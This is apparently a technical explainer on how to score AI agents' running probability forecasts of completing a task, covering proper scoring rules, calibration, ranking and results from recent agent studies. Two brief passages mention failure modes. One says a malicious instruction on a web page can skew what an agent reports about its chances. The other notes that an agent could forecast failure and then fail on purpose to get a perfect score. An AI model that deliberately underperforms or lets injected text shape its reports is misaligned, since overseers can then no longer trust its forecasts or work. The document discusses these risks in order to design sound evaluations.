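# Scoring an AI agent's running forecasts of whether it will complete its task

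## What a running forecast is and what it should equal

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It reads a file or a web page, takes an action such as editing code or running a command, looks at the result and acts again, until it submits its work or runs out of steps. At any point, the agent or a second model watching it can state a probability that the task will end in success. This probability is a running forecast. A whole attempt produces a sequence of these forecasts, all about the same final outcome and each based on more information than the last. Most methods for judging these sequences come from weather forecasting and statistics.

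*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineer who asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a login service. Before any code exists, a forecasting agent built on the same model estimates a 72% chance of success. Midway through the work, the estimate is 78%. Once the patch is complete, one reviewing agent estimates 92%, and another, told to look for bugs, estimates 85%. The patch fails. Overconfidence like this was typical. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of multi-file repairs to real software, reviewers built on GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average chance of success of 73%, but 35% of the patches worked.

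The engineer uses the forecast to decide, while the agent works, whether to let it continue, check what it has done, restart it, or take over herself. Suppose a check takes her ten minutes and always finds the fault if there is one, while a bad patch that slips through loses her an hour. Then checking saves time on average whenever the chance of failure is above one in six. She skips the check when the forecast of success is 92% and makes it when the forecast is 35%. The forecast therefore has to be accurate as a probability, not just higher for good runs than for bad ones. To decide whether to restart or take over, she also needs the chance of success after the change. A run with a 30% chance of success is worth keeping if a fresh start would have a 20% chance. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, call the gain from stepping in the "intervention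 advantage" and treat it separately from the risk of failure.

### The forecast and its target

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first step to the last (also called a trajectory, rollout or episode). The *history* at step $t$, written $H_t$, is everything the agent has seen and done up to that step, including the task description. The *outcome*, $Y$, is 1 if the run ends in success and 0 if it doesn't. The *running forecast*, $F_t$, is the probability, reported at step $t$, that the run will end in success. A *checkpoint* is a point at which an evaluator records and scores a forecast. Checkpoints can be at every step or only a few; Kaddour and colleagues took forecasts a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through.

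What should $F_t$ equal? Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define the target as

$$q_t = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid H_t),$$

the *true success probability* given the history so far. In practical terms: freeze the run at step $t$, let the same agent continue from there many times with the budget that remains, and count the share of continuations that succeed. The continuations differ because the model picks its words partly at random and because tools and websites don't always respond in the same way. *Divergent Paths* (2026) estimates the same quantity for runs in progress, using the history and a small set of finished runs at the same task with known outcomes.

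Besides the transcript, $q_t$ depends on which agent continues the run, who or what decides whether it succeeded, and the step budget $B$, the largest number of steps a run may take. On the same 100 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 35% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%. A patch can pass the tests in the repository and fail a stricter hidden set. An agent that has just located a bug is in a good position with forty steps left and probably a bad one with two, even if the history is identical. Until all three are specified, $q_t$ has no correct value. An agent that doesn't know its budget or its grader has to forecast those too, as part of forecasting its success.

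Once a patch is finished and the hidden tests give the same verdict every time, every continuation has the same outcome, so $q_t$ is exactly 0 or 1, even if nobody could tell which by reading the code. The patch that its reviewer gave a 92% chance of success had a true success probability of 0. If a monitor has access to only part of the history, such as the agent's commands but not its reasoning, the best forecast it can make is the average of $q_t$ over all the cases it can't distinguish from the current one.

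Confidence that the current step is correct differs from a forecast that the run will succeed. An agent can search correctly in a run that can no longer succeed, or get a command wrong and repair the damage one step later. Multiplying the step confidences doesn't give the chance of eventual success either. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step agent whose steps both depend on a single toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed only on heads, a confidence of ½ is exactly right at each step and the product is ¼, but the run succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the correct confidences and their product are the same, but the run never succeeds. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines the uncertainty of one turn separately from that of the whole run.

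Progress is also different from the probability of success, since an agent may have met nine of ten requirements and have almost no chance of meeting the tenth. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) separates estimates of current completion from forecasts of the final outcome. It covers eight models acting as embodied agents, which operate a body in a real or simulated space. The models were overconfident about both current completion and the final outcome. Late in a run, they overstated how much they had completed by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points.

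### Why the true probability moves

Unlike a progress bar, the true success probability can fall as well as rise. It falls when the agent deletes a file it needs and rises when a search finds the right documentation. Raghu and colleagues stress that a good forecast should follow the probability in both directions, so a drop in $F_t$ is not evidence of a poor forecaster.

There is nonetheless a strict rule about these movements. Given the history so far, the expected value of the next $q$ is the present one:

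$$\mathbb{E}[q_{t+1} \mid H_t] = q_t.$$

A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. We can see why the property holds by counting. Suppose 600 of 1,000 continuations from the same point succeed, so $q_t = 0.6$. In 250 of them, the next step uncovers the cause of the bug, and 225 of these go on to succeed. In the other 750, the next step uncovers nothing, and 375 succeed. After the next step, the success probability is therefore 0.9 a quarter of the time and 0.5 the rest of the time, which averages to 0.6. The average must equal $q_t$ because sorting the continuations into groups doesn't change how many of them succeed.

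The possible moves needn't be symmetric. Here $q_t$ has a one-in-four chance of a large rise and a three-in-four chance of a small fall. The rule excludes predictable moves. If a forecaster already expects its next forecast to be higher, it should raise the current one. Averaged over many runs, $q_t$ stays level from start to finish, provided that finished runs stay in the average at their final value of 0 or 1, even though $q_t$ changes within each run. An evaluator can test the forecasts for this property without knowing $q_t$.

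### Scoring one forecast

In an ordinary run, nobody observes $q_t$, so the evaluator has only the forecast and, at the end, a single outcome of 0 or 1. A *scoring rule* turns that pair into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well.

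The *Brier score* is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, $(F - Y)^2$. Lower is better, with 0 for a confident forecast that comes true and 1 for a confident forecast that doesn't. Its strict propriety takes one line. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score of a forecast $F$ is

$$q(1-F)^2 + (1-q)F^2 = (F-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot affect the last term, $q(1-q)$, and the squared term is zero only at $F = q$. When two forecasters judge the same runs at the same points, $q(1-q)$ is the same for both and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference between their average Brier scores therefore estimates the difference between their mean squared distances from $q$, even though $q$ is unknown.

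Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property, including the distance $|F - Y|$. If a run has $q = 0.8$, an honest forecast of 0.8 has an expected distance of 0.32, while a forecast of 1 has an expected distance of 0.20, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, the honest forecast does better, with an expected score of 0.16 compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 1.

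The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome: $\log F$ if the run succeeds, $\log(1-F)$ if it fails. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. The expected score, $q\log F + (1-q)\log(1-F)$, has its only maximum at $F = q$, so this rule is strictly proper too. It penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a run fails, raising the forecast from 0.99 to 0.9999 barely changes the Brier score, which is already 0.98, but lowers the log score (with natural logarithms) from about −4.6 to about −9.2. A forecast of exactly 1 gets minus infinity. This matters for agents because their forecasts can be far too high. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before the start of work averaged 99%, but its success rate was 22%.

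A proper scoring rule favors honest forecasts only on average. On a run with $q = 0.6$, an overconfident forecast of 0.99 scores better than an honest 0.6 whenever the run succeeds. The honest forecaster reliably scores better only over many runs, and the number needed depends on how far apart the two forecasters are. A score for a whole run can combine the scores from its checkpoints.

### Calibration, resolution and ranking

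A forecaster is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of all the runs to which it gives 0.7, 70% succeed. A forecaster that always reports $q_t$ is calibrated, but it's possible to be calibrated without reporting $q_t$. Lin and colleagues give the extreme example of a forecaster that always states the overall success rate. It is perfectly calibrated but has no *resolution*, which is the degree to which forecasts separate runs with different chances of success.

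The average Brier score contains both. Group the $N$ forecasts by their value, so that the forecaster gave the value $P_k$ to $n_k$ runs, of which a share $\bar y_k$ succeeded, and let $\bar y$ be the overall success rate. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(P_k - \bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

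Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name, a larger value is worse. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains reliability and resolution by replacing each forecast with the success rate of its group. Reliability is how much this replacement improves the Brier score, and resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast of the overall success rate.

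Some invented forecasters on 100 tasks, 35 of which succeed, show the sizes involved:

| Forecasts on the 100 tasks | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 on every task | 0.1444 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.3719 |
| 0.35 on every task | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| 0.6 on 50 tasks (30 succeed), 0.1 on 50 (5 succeed) | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2275 | 0.1650 |

A forecaster needs to know only the overall success rate to get from the top row to the middle one, but must know something about the individual tasks to reach the bottom row.

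*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the forecasts rank runs. It is the chance that a random successful run gets a higher forecast than a random failed one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Halving every forecast, or rescaling them in any other way that preserves their order, does not change AUROC. Raghu and colleagues object to relying on it because two agents can rank runs identically with very different probabilities, and decisions such as handing over to a human depend on the probabilities. The engineer's one-in-six threshold, for example, applies to the probability itself.

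Kaddour and colleagues report a case where correcting the forecasts fixed their calibration but not their ranking. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers had an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated and observed success rates, over groups of similar forecasts) of 0.42. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated probabilities to observed outcomes, reduced the error to 0.01. But an increasing curve cannot change the order of the forecasts, so the reviewers' AUROC stayed at 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The corrected forecasts matched the overall success rate on average but did little to distinguish patches that worked from patches that didn't.

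Weak ranking is common in this field. Oh and colleagues tested three measures of uncertainty, including the agent's stated confidence, on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents interact with simulated customers. With two models in two service areas each, AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. The pilot was small, and its measures were averages over whole runs rather than forecasts at a particular step, so it provides little evidence of how well a purpose-built running forecast could do.

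### Where the ideas come from

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau argued that existing scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", and he proposed a score that would not. It adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern figure. Ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting a 0.3 chance of rain every time, which was the actual frequency of rain on those ten occasions, would have scored 0.42. Brier also saw that forecasts can match observed frequencies without being useful, and that the most useful ones tend to be close to 0 or 1.

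*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy in 1956 with the first general description of all proper scoring rules for a finite set of outcomes, Savage in 1971 with using them as a foundation for subjective probability, and Gneiting and Raftery with the most general version. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) introduced the split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

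*Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984) introduced sequences of forecasts through the "prequential" (predictive sequential) approach to statistics. *Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk) describes this approach as judging a method by the success of its one-step-ahead forecasts, using only the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed, regardless of the strategy behind them. That suits an evaluator who cannot see inside a model. But Dawid's forecaster predicts something new each time, such as tomorrow's rain and then the next day's, so each forecast has its own outcome, whereas fifty forecasts from one agent run all share a single outcome. An evaluator who treats them as fifty independent trials will be far too confident in the result.

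Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, studied this kind of sequence as multi-step prediction. Examples include a daily forecast of the chance of rain on Saturday and the odds in a chess game, which change with every move. The paper is about learning to forecast rather than scoring forecasts. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the usual method corrects Monday's forecast only after Saturday's weather is known. Temporal-difference learning raises the forecast for days like Monday immediately, using Tuesday's forecast in place of the outcome. This substitution is sensible because of the martingale property, which means that if Tuesday's forecasts are right, Monday's forecast should have equaled their average.

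### Four forecasters and one interim test

A small invented task with two checkpoints is enough to try the various methods on. At checkpoint 1, the agent has a 0.5 chance of eventual success. Between the checkpoints, it runs an interim test that is equally likely to pass or fail. The success probability rises to 0.7 after a pass and falls to 0.3 after a failure. Of 100 runs, on average, 50 pass the test and 35 of those eventually succeed; the other 50 fail it and 15 of those eventually succeed. The true success probability satisfies the martingale rule because the average of 0.7 and 0.3 is 0.5, the probability at checkpoint 1.

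Four forecasters watch these runs. All of them correctly give 0.5 at checkpoint 1, and they see the same test result. They differ only in how much that result changes their forecasts.

| Forecaster | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2, test passed | Checkpoint 2, test failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Overreacting | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Timid | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Stuck | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

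The test result should change the forecast by 0.2. The overreacting forecaster changes its forecast by 0.4, as an agent might if it treated one passing test as near-proof that its patch works. The timid one changes its forecast by only 0.1, and the stuck one ignores the test.

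## Collecting the forecasts during a run

The four forecasters in the worked example supply a ready-made probability at each checkpoint. A real evaluator first has to elicit the probabilities from a language model, and decide who forecasts, what exactly to ask and when to ask it during the run. These decisions can reverse the verdict on the same forecasts.

### Who forecasts

Asking the agent itself for forecasts takes the least extra computation. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small agent write its next action on one line and a number from 0 to 100, inside a confidence tag, on the next. The agent has seen the whole history, including its own reasoning, and the forecast adds only a few words to each step. But the forecast becomes part of the run. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, the input to each round includes the agent's earlier forecasts, so a stated 95%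 at one step can influence both the forecast and the action at the next. An agent that has to forecast may succeed more or less often than the same agent would if it weren't asked to.

A separate agent can read the history and make forecasts without affecting the run. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the forecasting agents could read the repository but not change it or run code. They used the same model as the working agent, which could have biased them in its favor. In a small check on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average success probability of 0.74 and Gemini 3 Pro's patches 0.51, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches higher than its own (0.91 versus 0.72). Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favoritism can't be the main reason that forecasts are too high.

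By autumn 2026, several companies also offered "decision models", which answer a question with a probability instead of text. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, compared three of these with general models. An ordinary model can imitate them if its provider reveals token probabilities, the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word or word fragment. The evaluator asks a yes/no question and computes

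$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

If the model gives 0.54 to "Yes" and 0.06 to "No", the score is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9. Liu and colleagues tested how well such scores work for choosing useful actions and training other agents, so their results don't show how accurate the scores are as running forecasts.

Token probabilities from the agent's ordinary output are a different signal, because they measure how sure the model was of its next words. An agent can be very sure of the words in a bad plan, but the probabilities still carry some information about success. Before any training, the average next-token uncertainty of Hathidara's agent predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three test environments. Tool output has no such probabilities because the model didn't write it, so Mao (2026), in *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?*, proposes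 using only the reasoning before each tool call. If the provider hides the probabilities, Mao proposes sampling each step 5 to 10 times and measuring how well the samples agree, which multiplies the cost.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts the outcome from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes to produce each word. Lin and colleagues list probes among the signals that add almost no computation at each step, but a probe requires access to those activations. When an agent reads untrusted web pages, a malicious instruction on a page can change what the agent writes about its chances. A probe has an advantage over stated confidence here because it doesn't rely on what the agent writes, but it isn't immune, since the page also changes the activations.

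Finally, an evaluator can train a monitor on finished runs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, turned the token probabilities of each run into 48 features, such as how confidence changes between steps, and fitted a logistic regression to the outcomes. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, their sparser version had an expected calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.45 for stated confidence. Rescaling the token confidence of the last step with a single fitted number achieved most of that gain, reducing its error from 0.42 to 0.14. The features helped more with ranking, raising AUROC from 0.61 to 0.71. The monitor uses whole runs, and some of its features, such as the number of steps, are only final once the run is over, so an evaluator would have to refit it on partial histories to use it during a run.

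### Turning a raw signal into a probability

Most of these signals need a *recalibration map*, a function from the raw score to a probability, fitted on runs with known outcomes. Platt scaling uses two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\tilde F = \sigma\big(a \cdot \operatorname{logit}(F) + b\big), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(F) = \log\frac{F}{1-F},$$

where $\sigma$ is the inverse of the logit. A value of $a$ below 1 pulls forecasts toward the middle, a value above 1 pushes them apart, and $b$ shifts them all up or down. The fit picks the pair with the best log score. For a raw signal that isn't between 0 and 1, such as a log-probability, the signal itself takes the place of the logit.

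Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of success. It sorts the forecasts, takes the success rate at each value, and merges neighboring values whenever the higher one has the lower success rate. It is more flexible than Platt scaling but needs more data, because it can fit chance patterns in a small sample.

In the worked example, isotonic regression replaces the overreacting forecaster's 0.9 with 0.7 and its 0.1 with 0.3, which are the success rates after a passed and a failed test. Platt scaling does the same with $a \approx 0.39$ and $b = 0$, and it corrects the timid forecaster with $a \approx 2.09$. Recalibration makes both forecasters identical to the truthful one, but no map helps the stuck forecaster.

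Real signals are less tidy, but the maps still remove most of the average error. *EmbodiedMonitor* fitted a Platt-type map for each of its eight models, and the calibration error of the forecasts made during runs fell from 9–45% to 4–8%. A signal that ranks runs backwards is harder to correct. In experiments by Lin and colleagues on ALFWorld, a simulated household, the stated confidence of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.29, so failed runs tended to get higher forecasts than successful ones. An isotonic map can't reverse the order, so it gave every forecast nearly the same probability. The resulting forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated but useless for telling runs apart.

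The evaluator has to fit the calibration map on different runs from the ones being scored. Splitting the forecasts at random isn't enough, because forecasts from the same run share an outcome, and the map would then be tested on outcomes that were also used to fit it. If the agent attempted each task several times, all attempts at a task should stay on the same side of the split. The number of runs needed is manageable. Using 300 question-answering runs, Lin and colleagues found that maps fitted on 25 runs usually improved calibration, and maps fitted on 200 almost always did. A single map for all steps can still correct the average forecast while leaving late forecasts too high, as happened in that study.

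### What to ask

The true success probability depends on what counts as success, the remaining budget and the agent that continues, so the question should specify all three. Liu and colleagues state how many steps remain and ask for the probability of completing the task within them if "the same agent policy then continues". They don't give the environment's criteria for completion, which an evaluator should add wherever the grader is stricter than the task description.

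Small changes to the question change what the agent's stated probability measures. The agents in *EmbodiedMonitor* predict which requirements they will have met at the end and state their confidence that this list is exactly right. If an agent is 90% confident that it will meet only two of three requirements, it gives itself at most a 10% chance of meeting all three, so it would be wrong to record the 90% as its forecast of success.

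The wording of the prompt also affects the forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues told some reviewers of finished patches to look for bugs before estimating, which lowered the average forecast by 13 to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the drop was nearly the same for patches that worked (0.11) and patches that didn't (0.12), so a recalibration map could do the same job more cheaply. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the drop was larger on bad patches (0.18 against 0.05, and 0.16 against 0.08). A difference like that would help tell bad patches from good ones, but with 100 tasks neither result was statistically significant. The bug-hunting reviews also cost about twice as much.

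Some answers will be missing or unreadable, and the evaluator needs to decide how to score them before seeing any outcomes. Hathidara counted them as 0.5, but on WebShop, a simulated online shop, only 8% of the untrained agent's answers were in the right format. If bad formatting was equally common in successful and failed runs, about 85% of the pairs that AUROC compares were ties at 0.5, so AUROC had to be between roughly 0.42 and 0.58 however good the readable forecasts were. The reported value of 0.50 is therefore little evidence of what the agent knew.

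Counting a missing forecast as 50% can reward an agent for not answering under the Brier score, where lower is better. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before starting work scored 0.77, but leaving every answer blank would have scored 0.25. Dropping missing answers can also bias the score, since an agent may be more likely to garble its output when it is struggling with the task. It seems better to ask once more and then fall back on the last readable forecast, provided the evaluator reports how often this happened.

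### When to ask, and on which clock

An evaluator can ask at every step or at a few checkpoints, but the rule shouldn't depend on the forecaster. An agent that chose its own moments could speak up only when the outcome was obvious. To compare forecasts across runs, the evaluator also needs a clock:

- the step number $t$;
- the share of the budget used, $t/B$;
- the share of the run's realized length, $t/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps the run turned out to take.

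The step number and the fraction of the budget used are equivalent only if every run has the same budget. The tasks in *EmbodiedMonitor* allow between 2 and 15 rounds, so step 6 is three quarters of the way through an 8-round budget but less than halfway through a 15-round one.

The third clock is popular because it lines up short and long runs and, if every run is long enough, keeps all of them in the comparison at every point. But $T$ is unknown until the run ends, and it often depends on the outcome. Lin and colleagues ran an agent on 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, with a limit of six steps. The success rate was 77% among the 201 runs that took three steps and 13% among the 15 that reached the limit. Someone told after one step that the run is "one sixth complete" can therefore infer that it will reach the limit and probably fail.

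To measure the leak, Lin and colleagues fitted a regression on the step number alone, which had an AUROC of 0.56. Adding the run's final length raised the AUROC to 0.65, higher than the 0.59 of the agent's own forecasts, even though the regression used nothing the agent had read or written.

Measuring progress by step number or by $t/T$ can change the sign of the error. At step 1, the HotpotQA agent's average forecast was 0.49 and 66% of runs succeeded, so it looks underconfident. In the first quarter of $t/T$, the same agent looks overconfident. The first step of a three-step run is 33% of the way through, so only runs of four or more steps have a checkpoint in the first quarter. There were 55 of these runs, and 35% succeeded. Even if the agent had forecast 0.49 at the start of every run, its forecasts would have been 0.17 too low at step 1 and 0.14 too high in the first quarter. The step-number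 result is the relevant one for a monitor that has to act during the run.

Step number has its own complication, which is that the later checkpoints contain only runs that are still going:

| Step | Runs that reached it | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.13 |

Between steps 3 and 4, the average forecast fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The agent may not have lost confidence in any run, because the 201 runs that ended at step 3 are missing from the second average. If the forecasts at step 3 were 0.90 in those runs and 0.62 in the other 55, the average would fall this much without any forecast changing. To see whether forecasts change, the evaluator has to compare the same runs at both steps.

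A live monitor may use the fact that a run hasn't finished yet. On ALFWorld with a 50-step budget, runs on the easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and 97% succeeded, while runs on the hardest type took 46 steps and 14% succeeded. A run that is still going at step 45 is therefore more likely to fail, and a good forecast should reflect that. But if an evaluator pools all steps into one AUROC, long failed runs contribute many late steps, and any signal that falls with time will seem to predict the outcome. Hathidara found that step number and output length alone reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86 in three environments. Comparing successful and failed runs at the same step, preferably on the same task, corrects for this.

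The same step number can mean different things in different runs. Mao points out that one agent's third step may be a search and another's a calculation, and proposes grouping steps by type of action. An evaluator could similarly place checkpoints at events, such as the first test run or just before submission. The evaluator can see these events during the run, but not every run reaches every event.

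### Forecasts from agents at work

Kaddour and colleagues collected forecasts before, during and after the same 100 coding tasks, which required changing 107 lines across four files on average. Before each run, the forecaster received the task and the repository. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the run's steps, it also received the work so far. At the end, it received the finished patch. Each cell below gives the average forecast, with AUROC in parentheses.

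| Model (success rate) | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (0.35) | 0.70 (0.62) | 0.67 (0.53) | 0.63 (0.51) | 0.47 (0.53) | 0.73 (0.58) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (0.22) | 0.99 (0.53) | 0.87 (0.49) | 0.80 (0.64) | 0.67 (0.64) | 0.77 (0.51) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (0.27) | 0.64 (0.64) | 0.58 (0.62) | 0.37 (0.52) | 0.17 (0.52) | 0.61 (0.55) |

The average forecasts fell toward the success rate during the run, and Claude's fell below it. Forecasts fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the drop is not good evidence of learning. Claude's fell slightly more in the successful runs (0.46 against 0.38). Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". Only Gemini's ranking of tasks improved during the run. For all three models, forecasts made before any work ranked tasks a little better than reviews of the finished patch, but the intervals are wide.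 GPT's were 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after.

I wouldn't read a row of this table as one forecaster learning more over time. The final reviewer sees the patch but not the record of how the agent produced it, and it answers a different prompt. Claude's jump from 0.17 to 0.61 therefore reflects both new evidence and a new question. The three middle columns also measure time as $t/T$, which was possible only because the runs had already finished.

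In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the working agent itself for a forecast after every tool call. They ran ten model configurations from OpenAI and Anthropic on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, with a budget of 70 calls per task. Each time, they told the agent how many calls it had used and asked for its chance of resolving the issue with the rest. When an agent submitted early, they used its last forecast for all later steps. Every step therefore still covers every task, but later steps mix live forecasts with old ones from finished runs.

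All ten configurations were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Ranking improved significantly between the first step and the final review in four of the ten configurations. For the Sonnet models, ranking improved early but ended up worse than at the start, because their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they would solve and then rose more slowly on tasks they wouldn't. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

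Claude's forecasts rose during the work in one study and fell in the other. The model versions, the tasks, the clock and the forecaster all differed, so we can't tell from these two studies which differences caused the opposite trends. The instructions may also matter, because Barkan and colleagues told their agents that they were being evaluated on their forecasts rather than their success at the task, which could change how hard an agent works.

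The newest measurements come from *EmbodiedMonitor*, which tests models from autumn 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on simulated household tasks and shows them the remaining budget at every round. The models first expected almost complete success and lowered their predictions toward the actual result as they worked, but most were still too optimistic after the run ended. Their confidence during the run separated right from wrong predictions with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.81. That is much better than in the coding study, but the comparison overstates the newer models' advantage, because the household tasks range from waving a hand to multi-part chores and a forecaster can score well by recognizing which are easy.

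Forecasts made midway through a run look less promising on research tasks, in which an agent searches the web for an answer. According to *Last Step Matters* (2026), an agent with low confidence halfway through often switches to a new line of search and recovers, while one with high confidence can still go wrong. Compared with the average over the first 70% of the run, confidence at the last step was 15 points higher in correct runs and 6 points lower in incorrect ones. The paper therefore recommends using the final forecast to decide whether to retry, rather than interrupting a run based on an earlier one.

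## Scoring a whole run with a proper scoring rule

The last forecast alone may be enough for deciding whether to retry a finished task, but someone who wants to step in during a run needs the earlier forecasts to be good too. Raghu and colleagues therefore score every forecast against the final outcome and add up the results. Their Trajectory Proper Score is

$$\text{TPS}(F_{1:T}, Y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \, S(F_t, Y),$$

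where $T$ is the number of steps, $S$ is a strictly proper score such as the log score, and the $w_t$ are positive weights that sum to 1. The name covers a whole family of scores, one for each choice of $S$ and weights. Higher is better throughout, so the Brier score enters with a minus sign.

### Why honest forecasts get the best total

The central theorem is that a forecaster gets the best expected total score only by reporting the true success probability $q_t$ at every step, provided the weights are fixed in advance.

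The proof considers each step separately. At step $t$, the forecast $F_t$ has already been recorded and, given the history, the run will succeed with probability $q_t$. Because $S$ is strictly proper, any forecast other than $q_t$ has a lower expected score than $q_t$ does. Let $R_t$ be the difference between the expected scores of $q_t$ and $F_t$, which is positive unless $F_t = q_t$. Over the whole run, the forecaster's expected total is lower than a truthful forecaster's by the expected value of $\sum_t w_t R_t$. Since every weight is positive and no $R_t$ is negative, this shortfall is zero only if the forecasts are truthful at every step.

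With the Brier score, $R_t$ is $(F_t - q_t)^2$. The difference between two forecasters' average totals therefore again estimates the difference between their mean squared distances from $q_t$, now weighted over the steps.

The proof holds even when fifty forecasts are scored against one outcome and each forecast is close to the one before. It does not require the steps to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however closely the terms are related.

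Dependence does affect the error bars, because extra forecasts from the same run add no outcomes. The safe procedure is to compute one total per run and take the standard error across runs, or across tasks if the agent attempts each task several times. In the worked example, the expected gap in Brier score at checkpoint 2 reaches twice its standard error after about 340 runs for the truthful and timid forecasters, and after about 84 runs for the truthful and overreacting ones.

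The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't change its runs to improve its score. An agent forecasting its own success could get a perfect score by forecasting failure and then failing on purpose, which matters when someone trains the agent on the score.

### Scoring the four forecasters

All four forecasters say 0.5 at checkpoint 1, which gives each an expected Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.693. At checkpoint 2 they differ:

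| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.21 | −0.611 | 0.70 |
| Timid | 0.22 | −0.632 | 0.70 |
| Overreacting | 0.25 | −0.765 | 0.70 |
| Stuck | 0.25 | −0.693 | 0.50 |

The truthful forecaster has an expected Brier score of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, because the outcome is still uncertain. A forecast that differs from the truthful one adds the square of the difference. The timid forecaster is always off by 0.1, which adds 0.01, and the overreacting and stuck ones are always off by 0.2, which adds 0.04. With equal weights on the two checkpoints, the Brier score for the whole run is 0.230 for the truthful forecaster, 0.235 for the timid one and 0.250 for the other two.

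AUROC can't separate the first three forecasters, because all of them give higher forecasts to runs that passed the interim test.

The stuck forecaster's 0.5 is calibrated, but it scores worse than the truthful forecast because it uses less information. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) notes that, in general, if two forecasters both make the best use of what they know and one knows more, a strictly proper score favors the better-informed one on average. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning should therefore outscore one that sees only its commands, if both use their information well.

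### Brier, log or something asymmetric

The Brier score ranks the overreacting and stuck forecasters equally, while the log score ranks the overreacting one clearly last. Both scores are strictly proper, so both rank the truthful forecaster first, but strictly proper scores can differ on which of two wrong forecasters is worse.

Raghu and colleagues describe the options with a family of scores that has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

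$$S_{\alpha,\beta}(F,1) = -\int_F^1 c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta}\,dc, \qquad S_{\alpha,\beta}(F,0) = -\int_0^F c^{\alpha}(1-c)^{\beta-1}\,dc.$$

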